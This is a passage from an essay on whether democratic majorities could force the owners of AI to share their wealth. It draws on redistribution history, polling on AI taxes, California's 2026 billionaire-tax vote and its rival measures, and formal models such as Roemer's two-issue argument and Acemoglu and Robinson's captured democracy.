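Other scholars give more credit to organised politics. Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) argue that many voters know enough to choose a party that represents their interests, even if their views on particular issues are inconsistent. Parties simplify that choice and let voters act together. Voters with different concerns used parties to form the coalitions that built the welfare state.

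The French economist Thomas Piketty puts more weight on conflict. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025), he argues that unions and left-wing parties won progressive taxes, public health insurance and labour rights during the twentieth century, when crises gave them the opportunity. He also doubts that Western property owners would have accepted progressive income taxes without pressure from the Soviet Union and international communism. He acknowledges that income tax became steeply progressive after the First World War, but he traces both world wars partly to the extreme inequality before 1914. In his account, war is therefore partly a result of class conflict rather than a separate cause of redistribution.

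The two accounts conflict less when read as explanations of different things. Scheve and Stasavage explain top tax rates, which the Cato Institute review notes had only a weak relationship with the strength of the left. Huber and colleagues measured the combined effect of taxes and benefits on household incomes, and found that unions and long periods of left-wing government go with more redistribution. Left-wing parties and unions could therefore have built the welfare state, largely with money from ordinary taxpayers, while it took mass war to push top rates to 70% or more. This is a problem for electoral correction because an AI economy would need both a generous system of payments and a very heavy tax on a few owners to fund it.

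Piketty also argues that the pressure has since weakened because parties no longer divide voters as clearly into rich and poor. From the 1950s to the 1980s, in nearly every Western democracy, people with less income, wealth and education voted for the left and people with more voted for the right, so elections were largely about redistribution. Since then, university graduates have moved to the left while the wealthy have stayed on the right. Each side now has its own elite, and many poorer people feel abandoned and don't vote. Among those who do, people in small towns and rural areas increasingly vote differently from people in big cities.

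He thinks parties could reunite these groups, which they held together for much of the last century. AI might help by giving teachers, office workers and warehouse workers the same grievance at the same time. But Piketty's history suggests that a shared grievance leads to redistribution only when parties and unions organise around it.

### The United States since 1980

The United States is the hardest recent case for anyone who trusts elections to limit inequality, because it held free elections throughout the decades in which top incomes rose sharply. By about 2013 the top 1% received just under 20% of the country's income, double their share in 1963, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Political Calculations Behind Growing Inequality*.

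Bonica, McCarty and colleagues (2013), in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?*, point out that the gains went mainly to the top 1%, and even to the top 0.01%. Groups that small should be easy to outvote, and the argument that voters would make an AI-enriched elite share its wealth relies on the same reasoning. Bonica and colleagues explore five reasons why voters didn't slow the rise in inequality.

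Republicans and many Democrats came to accept a freer kind of capitalism, with lower top tax rates, less support for cash benefits and less regulation, so voters who wanted something different had fewer candidates offering it. This fits Piketty's account of the left, although rising hardship could bring the old programme back.

The electorate is also richer than the population. Non-citizens can't vote in national elections, and between 1972 and 2002 their share of the voting-age population quadrupled while they went from fairly well off to disproportionately poor. In *Immigration and the Median Voter's Incentive to Redistribute Income*, Rosenthal and Eibner found that the median voter's income had barely changed relative to the mean, despite the large rise in inequality. By Meltzer and Richard's logic, that voter had little reason to demand more redistribution than before. To that extent,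 the American case shows that inequality can rise without affecting the median voter much, but AI that replaced most workers would affect the median voter.

Poor citizens often don't vote. In the 2020 presidential election, 53% of citizens with family incomes below $30,000 reported voting, compared with 83% of those above $100,000, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Losing an income can itself reduce turnout. *Making Unequal Democracy Work* (Schafer 2021) found that in Italy turnout fell by three percentage points when a household stopped earning any taxable income. A drop of that size would do little to weaken a majority made up of most of the workforce, but it reduces voting among the people with the most to gain.

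Bonica and colleagues argue that rising prosperity also reduced demand for government social insurance, because as real incomes and wealth grew, more people felt able to manage without it. AI might have the same effect if cheap goods or shares in AI companies made most people better off, but not if people lost their wages and had nothing to replace them.

Money in politics is another possible factor. In 2012, 31,385 people, one in ten thousand Americans, gave 28% of all disclosed political contributions, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *The Political 1% of the 1% in 2012* (2013). Bonica and colleagues also point to lobbying and the jobs that politicians and officials can get after leaving office. But in a separate brief, two of them, Bonica and Rosenthal, find little evidence that donations are driving the growth of wealth at the top. They think big donors matter more by influencing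 which problems politicians pay attention to.

Tax cuts for the rich may also increase their political donations. *Income Inequality and Campaign Contributions* (Larcinese and Parmigiani, 2026) found that the 1986 tax reform, which cut taxes on high incomes, caused a spike in donations, mostly from top earners. Members of Congress who had voted for the reform benefited more. Such tax cuts can therefore help fund the campaigns of politicians who will defend them.

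Finally, American institutions make it hard to pass laws. A bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and a minority of senators can block most bills with the filibuster. Small states also have as many senators as large ones. Amending the constitution is harder still. The Roosevelt Institute's *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* argues that in a very unequal economy, these obstacles protect whoever is already ahead. If AI raised the owners' income quickly, a majority that wanted a share would have to pass new laws, and the owners would only need to block them.

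Money and institutions can't fully explain tax cuts for the rich, because other countries made them too. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004, although private money plays a much smaller role in their politics. Scheve and Stasavage see this as evidence against the view that the rich simply buy their tax cuts. Stricter campaign finance rules would therefore not guarantee a majority for taxing an AI-enriched elite.

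### Which of these causes would survive automation?

War service, strikes, fear of revolution and elections have all been credited with making the rich share, and most of these pressures existed at the same time. Once most men could vote, the voters were also the people who worked in the factories and filled the armies, so it is hard to tell how much the vote achieved alone. AI could leave people with the vote but without the other sources of pressure.

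War service is already a much weaker reason to tax the rich. Scheve and Stasavage argue that drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary, so the conditions behind the high taxes of the twentieth century are unlikely to return. Fully automated forces would remove the remaining need for soldiers. Automation would also weaken strikes, and parties that campaigned for the poor would have less help from unions.

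Fear of revolution might last longer, because it depends more on how many people are angry, and how angry they are, than on whether they have jobs. It has even led rulers who faced no real elections to redistribute wealth. Acemoglu and colleagues give the Shah of Iran's 1963 land redistribution as a plausible case of a dictator reducing inequality to make his regime more secure. But governments have feared crowds partly because soldiers and police might refuse to fire on them, and machines that followed orders would remove that risk.

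Women's suffrage may be the closest thing to a test of what elections can do on their own. In the decades when American women gained the vote, they were not conscripted and far fewer of them than men had paid jobs, yet public spending rose after they began to vote. The test is imperfect, since many of them lived with men who worked and could be conscripted, and their own unpaid work was hard to do without. They also won fairly modest sums for causes such as public health, whereas an AI-era majority would be asking for much of the income of the country's richest people.

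## Do voters today want to tax the winners from AI?

Voters can force the elite to share its wealth only if a majority wants this and cares enough to vote on that basis. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI companies should pay more, but how many say so depends heavily on the question. And in November 2026, Californians voted down a tax on about 200 billionaires that had led comfortably in an early poll.

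### What people tell pollsters

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half the shares of the largest AI companies in a public fund through a one-time 50% tax on their stock, according to HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. The polling firm Verasight found that 69% of Americans supported the transfer, as TNW reported in *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support fell only to 64% when the question mentioned Sanders, according to TechRadar.

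Another Verasight survey, reported in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, found less support. It listed seven policies on AI and let people tick any they would ask politicians to adopt. The most popular, ticked by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Free retraining followed with 37.3%, and 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. The two surveys asked about different policies, so format alone doesn't explain the gap between 69% and 40%. Still, it is easier to agree with a proposal than to pick it from a list, and voting in an election is more like picking from a list.

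Support also depends on what the money would fund. The progressive polling group Data for Progress asked voters about a tax on AI companies and varied what it would pay for. Job training and job creation each got 74% support, unemployment insurance got 70%, and a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, got 59%. Fortune (2026) drew a similar conclusion from a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris, in which workers wanted help through the transition, "not a check to sit it out".

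Basic income is less popular when the question doesn't mention AI companies. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans opposed a payment of $1,000 a month to all adults, and in 2016 about 77% of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in a referendum. This is a problem for the idea that voters would make an AI-enriched elite share its wealth. Retraining is useful only while there are jobs to train for, so if AI did nearly all the work, the majority would need the kind of payment that voters now like least.

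Question wording can also inflate support for a policy. One poll asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep innovating, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers, according to Gizmodo. Among those who had backed Kamala Harris in 2024 the figure was 67%, and among Donald Trump's supporters it was half. The second option included an argument against itself, and a company running a campaign would describe the choice very differently.

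CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a fairer test, a survey of 79 economic policies that gave people arguments for and against. CSAIP warns that some policies large enough to match the problem "face an uphill battle" with the public. It wants the gains from AI to reach everyone, so it has no obvious reason to play down support for redistribution.

Americans are suspicious of the AI industry. In a CBS News (2026) poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped.

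Suspicion can lead to demands other than redistribution. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, note that progressives and Trump supporters have joined the same local campaigns against data centres. Those campaigns are about electricity bills and the environment, and the polls in the essay are about regulation. In one from May 2025, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. A majority might therefore prefer to slow AI down or regulate it, and never tax its owners.

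### Does warning people about automation change what they want?

Voters might not demand more redistribution even if they understood how automation could affect jobs. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave some American workers information about how automation was affecting jobs or might affect them in future, then compared their views with those of workers who had not read it. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

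Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues found a similar gap between concern about inequality and support for policies to reduce it in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015). Showing Americans personalised information about income inequality made them much more likely to call it a serious problem but barely changed their views on most taxes and benefits. Low trust in government explained part of the gap, since someone can think the rich have too much and still doubt that politicians would spend the money well.

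The exception was the estate tax, which the United States levies on large inheritances. Support for it doubled when people learned how few families paid it. Many had apparently opposed the tax because they thought they might have to pay it. Telling voters how few people would pay a tax on the owners of AI companies should raise support for that tax too, provided voters believe it will stay as narrow as its supporters promise.

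Reading a few paragraphs in a survey is also very different from losing a job. In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013), Yotam Margalit used repeated interviews with the same Americans during the financial crisis that began in 2007. People who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, and the change was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. It faded as they found work again. If AI removed jobs permanently, the change might last, so Zhang's null result is better evidence about voters before a shock than after one. But that change might come too late if the elite's position became irreversible before most people had lost anything.

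### How workers exposed to automation vote

Some people have already lost their jobs to automation, mostly in factories. Researchers have compared workers who are more and less exposed to it, and the results depend on whether they look at opinions or votes.

People's opinions fit the simple economic prediction fairly well. Thewissen and Rueda's *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019) used European surveys and found that people in occupations at higher risk of automation wanted more redistribution. The effect was stronger among people with higher incomes, who had more to lose.

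Voters facing automation have often supported the right instead of candidates who promise to tax the winners. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied elections in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015, when factories were installing industrial robots. People whose backgrounds made them more vulnerable to the robots were more likely to support the radical right. In the United States, *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that Donald Trump made larger gains in 2016 in places with more robots. It estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin without the increase in robots in the years before the election.

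Zhang suspects that some workers blame immigrants or foreign factories for jobs lost to machines. But in Zhang's own experiments, workers who learned about automation didn't become any friendlier to immigration or trade, which suggests that misplaced blame isn't the full explanation. These workers may have held their views on immigration and trade for other reasons.

AI might affect voting differently from robots because it also threatens accountants, translators and programmers. Many of them have degrees and live in big cities, where the radical right is weak. Workers would also find it harder to blame foreigners if a manager announced that software was taking over their department. Nobody yet has election results from a country where AI has replaced a large share of office workers.

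### Why the people who lose may not vote together

Even a large shock would reach people at different times, and those it hasn't reached may not expect it. In a 2015 Pew survey, 65% of Americans expected that within fifty years machines would do much of the work humans do, yet 80% of workers expected their own job to exist in much the same form then. That confidence may have weakened since. Only 34% of people in a Blue Rose Research (2026) survey said they had a secure job, though some of the others presumably had no job.

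People are also divided by whether they own investments. In the same survey, 38% said they had a retirement or investment account and 28% said they owned stocks or bonds. In Bloomberg's review of pension funds, the average fund held 44% of its money in technology companies. A saver with $50,000 in such a fund would lose $2,200 if a new tax lowered technology share prices by 10%. A dividend from the tax could easily make up for this, but share prices would fall first, and opponents of the tax would tell savers about the loss.

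Homeowners are a larger group, and a tax that exempts them can still alarm them. In 2020, California voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have raised property taxes on large businesses but not on homes. Many voters understood the measure but didn't trust what would come next. In a poll that October, 56% of likely voters thought it was only a first step towards similar changes for homes, according to Local News Matters.

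### Roemer's two-issue argument

Voters also care about things other than money. In *Why the Poor Do Not Expropriate the Rich* (1998), the economist John Roemer showed how a second issue can keep taxes low even when most people would gain from a 100% tax, everyone understands this, and the tax does no economic damage. He used religion as the second issue, but immigration works the same way.

Imagine a country of 100 voters in which 70 earn 50, 20 earn 150 and 10 earn 350. The mean income is 100, so a 100% tax with equal payments would leave everyone with 100. If taxes were the only issue, the 70 poorer voters would outvote the other 30.

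Now suppose that 40 voters firmly want less immigration and 40 firmly want more, and that each group has a party on its side. The remaining 20 are halfway between the parties, and they are the people who earn 150. The argument then runs as follows:

1. While people care only a little about immigration, they vote according to income and the high tax wins.
2. As immigration matters more to them, poor voters with firm views become unwilling to switch parties for money. The tax is worth 50 to each of them, so once having the right immigration policy is worth more than 50, no promise about tax will win them over.
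3. Each party now has 40 safe votes, and the 20 in the middle decide the election.
4. Immigration gives those 20 no reason to prefer either party, so they choose on tax. A 100% tax would cost each of them 50, and they vote for whichever party offers the lower rate.
5. A party that insisted on 100% would lose by 60 to 40. It cuts its rate to stay competitive, its rival goes lower still, and the bidding continues towards zero, although 70 of the 100 voters would still gain from the full tax.

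Roemer's result depends on people with moderate views on the second issue having a higher average income than the country as a whole. If the 20 swing voters in the example earned 50, both parties would compete by offering higher taxes.

AI could break this condition, because when a tiny elite receives most of the income, almost any large group of ordinary voters earns less than the mean. The swing voters on immigration would then want a high tax too. Roemer's mechanism therefore protects a large upper middle class much better than a few AI billionaires. It would matter most early on, if AI at first enriched skilled professionals and they were also the swing voters.

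Prejudice can reduce support for redistribution more directly. *Racism, Xenophobia, and Distribution* (Roemer, Lee and Van der Straeten, 2007) distinguishes the bundling of issues from an "anti-solidarity effect", in which voters oppose benefits because they dislike some of the people who would receive them. Higher inequality wouldn't remove that objection. Restricting a dividend to citizens might remove it, but would exclude immigrants who had also lost their jobs.

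### California's billionaire tax

The closest thing to a recent test was the vote on a billionaire tax in California, where many of the people who have grown rich from technology live. Californians can put a law on the ballot by petition, without the legislature, so the vote measured what the public wanted more directly than an election between parties does. The tax's supporters needed 874,641 signatures and reported more than 1.5 million, according to TIME (2026).

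The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the measure to replace federal money that a 2025 budget law had cut from health programmes. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, cites an estimate that about 1.3 million Californians will lose their public health insurance by 2029–30 because of the law.

The measure, Proposition 40, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026. They could have paid in 2027 or, for an extra charge, over five years. The tax mostly excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, and 90% of the revenue was reserved for health care, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's explanation for voters, *Proposition 40* (2026).

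The rate rose gradually between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so a person with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5%. Mark Zuckerberg, with about $200 billion, would have owed around $10 billion. Roughly 200 people would have been liable, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). The California Budget & Policy Center counts about 250 billionaires in the state, with over $2 trillion between them.

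#### The dispute over revenue

The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, said only that it would probably raise tens of billions. Researchers at the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution estimated about $30 billion, partly because billionaires with nearly 30% of the taxable wealth had already left California, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The California Budget & Policy Center gives Hoover's figure as closer to $40 billion.

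Opponents argued that the state would lose money in the long run because billionaires who left would stop paying income tax there. Hoover estimated that the tax would raise $30 billion but leave the state $38.9 billion worse off overall, which implies about $69 billion in lost income tax from departures. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax. At that rate, the losses would take at least 69 years to reach $69 billion.

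A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters found that California's billionaires together paid about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, 2.4% of the total. Even if they all left for good, the lost income tax would take about nine years to offset $30 billion and 31 years to offset $100 billion. These figures exclude interest and the effect of any businesses that would follow their owners. Still, Hoover's result depends on both a large exodus and a much higher estimate of what the departing billionaires would have paid.

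The threat to leave was real for some people, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who began moving out of California before the January 1 cutoff. Zuckerberg agreed with Meta, before the vote on the tax, to stay in the state for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances. In return he would get non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

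#### The campaign

California's billionaire tax began with a clear lead. KQED's *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax* reported an early University of California, Berkeley poll that found 52% of registered voters in favour, 33% against and 15% undecided. By October, Berkeley found 45% in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided. The Associated Press declared the tax defeated on November 9, when the partial count was 47.2% for and 52.8% against (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Excluding the undecided, support fell from 61% to 51% and then to 47%.

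One explanation, given in Hwang's headline, is that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The main opposition committee raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin. If the billionaires' $378 million worked, it was a good investment, since it was less than 1.3% of even the $30 billion estimate. Two hundred people who each stand to lose a fortune have a much stronger reason to fund a campaign than millions who might each gain a little.

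Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, tried to keep the billionaire tax off the ballot and became its best-known opponent. He argued that billionaires could avoid a state tax by moving and called instead for a federal minimum tax on very wealthy people. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's state affiliates also opposed the measure, but the state Democratic Party narrowly endorsed it, according to KQED's *California Democratic Party Endorses Billionaire Tax, Splitting with Newsom*. Voters who looked to Democratic politicians for guidance got conflicting advice.

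Opponents also appealed to people who were far from being billionaires. In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, they warned that the legislature could later extend the tax to the assets of "ALL Californians". The same fear had helped defeat Proposition 15.

#### Propositions 41 and 42

The opposition committee also backed two rival measures on the same ballot. Proposition 41 required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes. It also barred those taxes from bypassing the state's spending limit, as the billionaire tax would have done. Proposition 42 banned new taxes on financial assets and other personal property, along with most retroactive taxes. If either measure passed with more yes votes than Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, the courts could block the tax even if a majority had approved it.

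Supporters of Proposition 42 advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, which Proposition 40 already exempted. Billionaires gave the campaign $159 million, and firefighters' and police organisations joined it (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026). Newsom also endorsed the measure. With 96% of votes counted, Proposition 42 led by 2.6 points and the Associated Press expected it to pass (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026).

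The rival measure, Proposition 42, effectively raised the share of the vote that the tax, Proposition 40, needed to be safe. Proposition 42 had 5,612,642 yes votes in the November 9 count. Proposition 40 would have needed more yes votes than that, or more than 51.3% of the votes cast on it. It fell short of a majority, but even if it had won 51%, a court could have struck it down.

The ban restricts the legislature more than it restricts voters, who can still amend the state constitution by another ballot measure. The union plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find the money for health care. So the billionaires have not reached consolidation in California, but they have made it harder for a future government to act quickly, and they did so before AI had caused mass unemployment.

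#### How much does the result reveal?

California is a Democratic state, and almost nobody who voted on the tax would have had to pay it, yet it failed. This is strong evidence that a majority won't tax the rich just because they are few.

The California case is weaker evidence about how voters would treat an AI-enriched elite after mass job loss. Most Californians still had work, and the campaign was about health care. Nobody would have received a cheque, and healthy people with private insurance might not have noticed any benefit. Divided among about 39 million residents, $100 billion is equivalent to a single payment of roughly $2,500 each. A permanent dividend that replaced most people's wages would be a much larger and more visible benefit.

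A national tax would also weaken the argument that billionaires would leave, since moving from California to Nevada is much easier than leaving the United States. Some opponents said they wanted to tax billionaires in another way. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's federation of unions, publicly thanked them for saying so and promised to work with them on new proposals. The opponents' response to a specific proposal will make their sincerity easier to judge.

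It is also normal for ballot measures to fail. Of the 410 initiatives that have qualified for the California ballot since 1911, only 141 have become law, according to figures in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026). On the same day that Californians rejected the billionaire tax, they approved a different tax on the rich.

### Why some taxes on the rich win

That other tax was Proposition 3, which made permanent an income tax on high earners that voters first approved in 2012. It applies to people making more than about $360,000 a year and helps pay for schools. Nearly 59% of voters supported it in the early count (Echelman 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). If the same people voted on both measures, at least one voter in nine supported the tax on high incomes and opposed the tax on billionaires.

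Votes elsewhere have been just as mixed. In 2022 Massachusetts voters narrowly approved a surtax on incomes above $1 million, which was expected to raise about $2 billion, according to Accounting Today. In 2024 Washington State voters chose to keep a tax on large capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares. In November 2025 Swiss voters overwhelmingly rejected a 50% tax on very large inheritances.

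| Vote | Tax on the rich | Purpose | New or existing | Support for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2022 | Extra 4% on income above $1 million | Education, transport | New | About 52% |
| California, 2022 (Proposition 30) | Extra 1.75% on income above $2 million | Electric cars, wildfires | New | About 42% |
| Washington State, 2024 | 7% on capital gains above roughly $250,000 | Education, childcare | Existing | About 64% |
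| Switzerland, 2025 | 50% on inheritances above 50 million francs | Climate | New | About 22% |
| California, 2026 (Proposition 3) | Higher rates on income above about $360,000 | Schools | Existing | Nearly 59% |
| California, 2026 (Proposition 40) | 5% of net worth above $1 billion, once | Mostly health care | New | About 47% |

The two taxes with the narrowest targets both lost. The Swiss inheritance tax would have applied to only about 2,500 people, yet nearly four in five voters opposed it. The Swiss government and business groups warned, much as Newsom did in California, that rich people would leave and the taxes they already paid would be lost. A tax on a few very rich people is open to this argument because so much of the revenue depends on where each of them lives.

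Taxes on income did better than taxes on fortunes, but they can still lose. In 2022, California voters rejected Proposition 30, an income tax on multimillionaires. Opponents called it a favour to the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose drivers would soon have to use electric cars. Newsom appeared in many television advertisements against it, and its support fell between September and early October, according to CalMatters (2022). The state's two largest teachers' unions also opposed it, while the Democratic Party supported it. The election analyst Paul Mitchell told KQED that the strange alliances confused voters.

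The purpose of a tax also seems to matter. All three winners in the table helped pay for education, while both measures to fund climate policy lost. But the winners also had fewer powerful opponents on the left. In Massachusetts, unions funded the campaign for the surtax and outspent its wealthy opponents, while in California the teachers' unions fought both Proposition 30 and Proposition 40. Six votes are too few to separate the appeal of schools from the support of the people who work in them. *Lessons From the 2022 State Ballot Measures* (Auxier, 2022) concludes that voters are neither for nor against taxes in general and that the result depends on the details of each measure.

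Public opinion may also have turned against taxes during 2026. In June, voters in San Francisco, one of the most left-wing cities in the country, rejected a higher tax on large companies whose top executives earn at least 100 times as much as their ordinary employees. CalMatters (2026) described the result as part of a wider drop in support for tax increases across California. Los Angeles County narrowly passed a tax to fund health care in the same election, but it was a sales tax, which everyone pays.

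Both existing taxes won easily. Voters in Washington and California had seen them operate for years, and the rich had not all left. Schools had also come to depend on the money, so the taxes' opponents were now the ones proposing a risky change. Of the four new taxes, only the one in Massachusetts passed, and it passed narrowly.

An AI tax large enough to support most of the population would have much in common with the taxes that voters have rejected, since it would be new, very large and aimed at a few people who could threaten to leave. Voters might accept it more easily if it grew out of a small, familiar tax that funded a modest dividend people had come to count on. But a majority would have to back that small tax while most people still have jobs and the need is hard to see. In California, Proposition 42 now stops the legislature from enacting a small tax on AI shares unless voters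 first change the constitution again.

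## Can money and AI persuasion defeat a majority?

California's billionaires spent their money on winning over voters, who then rejected the tax. Even if most people still want a tax, its opponents can try to stop the government from passing it. Suppose that in a district of 100 voters, 60 want a tax on AI companies and 40 don't. Most care more about other issues, and only 4 of the 60 would change their vote over the tax. If opposing the tax brings the local representative enough campaign money to win 6 other votes, opposing it is the safer choice. That would change if mass unemployment raised the number who would switch from 4 to 20, because few campaigns can win that many votes by spending more.

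### Whose opinions become law?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) ran the best-known test of how far American policy follows public opinion. They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and among people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which side 43 powerful interest groups were on.

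Middle-income people's views predict policy fairly well on their own. But middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so Gilens and Page used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each group's views while holding the others' constant. The estimated effect of middle-income people's views then fell almost to zero, while the effects of affluent people and interest groups, especially those representing business, remained large. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured.

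The data also show how hard it is for any majority to change policy. Even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time. That favours the owners of AI, who would only have to block a new tax.

Critics reanalyzed the same data and drew a milder conclusion. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the middle-income group got the outcome it wanted 47% of the time and the affluent 53%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the regression tends to greatly underestimate the middle-income group's influence because it has to separate the effects of two closely correlated sets of opinions.

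Gilens and Page defended their result in a reply reproduced on Election Law Blog, writing that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over what their government does. On this view, people in the middle often get what they want because richer people happen to want it too. The middle's winning about half of its disputes with the rich doesn't refute this, since a coin toss would give the same result. But that record is hard to reconcile with an affluent class that gets its way whenever it disagrees with everyone else.

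A household at the 90th percentile is also much less wealthy than an AI-enriched elite. It might include a lawyer and a software engineer, both of whom AI could replace. If AI did replace them, affluent professionals and middle-income people would both want a share of the elite's wealth. That alignment almost never occurs in the data from 1981 to 2002. The majority would gain some influential allies, unless the professionals' influence came from the incomes they had lost.

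European studies help show how much the influence of better-off citizens depends on campaign money. Private donations play a far smaller part in elections in the Netherlands and Germany than in the United States. Yet Schakel, in *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (2021), and Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, in *Not Just Money* (2021), found that policy followed the views of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. The gap may be modest. Persson and Sundell titled their comparison of many countries *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024). In a review of the field, *Political Inequality in Rich Democracies* (2023), Elsässer and Schäfer conclude that most research finds some bias towards the better-off.

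Legislators may favor the well-off even without being lobbied, because most are university-educated professionals who live among people like themselves and hear more about the problems of accountants than those of cleaners. If this matters as much as money, strict limits on donations won't remove the bias, but legislators might take AI seriously as soon as it threatened their friends' careers.

### A popular tax that parliament rejected

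France came close to a direct test in 2025. The economist Gabriel Zucman had proposed that anyone with more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax every year. A person with €1 billion who already paid €5 million in other taxes would owe another €15 million. The tax would have applied to about 1,800 households, and Zucman expected it to raise around €20 billion a year. In September the polling firm Ifop found that 86% of French people supported it.

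The National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, had passed the tax in February by 116 votes to 39, with most of its 577 members absent or abstaining. The Senate rejected it in June. When supporters proposed it again in October as part of the budget, the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172.

The poll probably overstates support for the tax. The Socialist Party, which backed the tax, commissioned the poll, and respondents had not yet experienced a campaign like California's. Opponents were already pointing, though, to the founders of the French AI company Mistral, who owned shares worth a fortune on paper but had far too little cash to pay 2% of that value each year.

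The Assembly vote doesn't prove that money bought the result either. Left-wing parties supported the tax and held only about a third of the seats. The centre, the conservatives and the far-right National Rally opposed it. With support at 86%, many National Rally voters must have liked the tax, but they had chosen a party best known for its position on immigration. Roemer's two-issue argument predicts this kind of outcome.

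### How an elite can buy back what it loses at the polls

Acemoglu and colleagues used the idea of captured democracy to explain why new democracies often stay unequal. The formal model behind it comes from Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*. It explains how giving people the vote can leave policy exactly as it was:

1. In each period, an elite and the citizens compete to set economic policy, and the side with more power wins.
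2. The citizens' practical power varies unpredictably. They might organise a general strike one year and stay at home the next. In a democracy, the vote adds a fixed amount of formal power.
3. The elite has few votes, so its power depends on what its members spend on lobbying, campaigns or, in some of the historical cases, armed men. Each member decides separately how much to give.
4. Members keep giving until another dollar would cost them more than it adds to their expected gain from controlling policy.
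5. When the citizens win the vote, the elite's chance of controlling policy falls. What its members would gain from control is the same as before, so they raise their spending until they are back at the old odds.

Acemoglu and Robinson call the result invariance. The constitution has changed and the elite is somewhat poorer, but it is just as likely to set policy as before.

A simplified version makes the logic easier to check. Let *R* be what each member of the elite gains if the elite controls policy, *φ* the power that a dollar buys, and *m* the citizens' average practical power. Suppose also that weak popular pressure is common and very strong pressure is rare, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The elite's chance of controlling policy is then:

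1 − *m*/(*φR*)

The vote does not appear in the formula because the elite has spent enough to cancel it. This works only while the extra spending costs less than the elite's members stand to gain, so a vote that gave citizens enough power would not be worth offsetting. If *φR* is smaller than *m*, nobody in the elite finds it worth giving anything.

The table uses invented numbers. Controlling policy is worth $40 billion to the elite as a whole, *φ* is 1, and matching the citizens' average practical power would take $1 billion, with another $1 billion to match their votes.

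| Members of the elite | Gain to each | Elite's chance of setting policy | Total spending without elections | Total spending with elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.4 billion | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $4 billion | 75% | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | 95% | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

The prize is the same in every row. In an elite of a hundred, each member leaves the spending to the others, because a donor pays the full cost of a donation but receives only a hundredth of the benefit. In an elite of two, each member receives half the benefit and so has more reason to donate. An elite's small size therefore makes it easy to organise, as well as easy to outvote.

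AI would change most of the model's terms in the elite's favour. It would raise *R*, because a tax on AI fortunes would take far more from each owner than present taxes do. There might also be few owners. Automation would lower *m* by making strikes useless. For an elite of ten members, halving *m* raises the chance of control from 75% to 87.5%. The vote would keep its formal weight, but in this model that affects only how much the elite has to spend.

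*φ* could rise or fall. AI could make a dollar buy more influence by writing better advertisements, drafting amendments and talking to voters one at a time. But if voters dislike the people spending the money, an extra dollar might buy very little influence or even help the other side.

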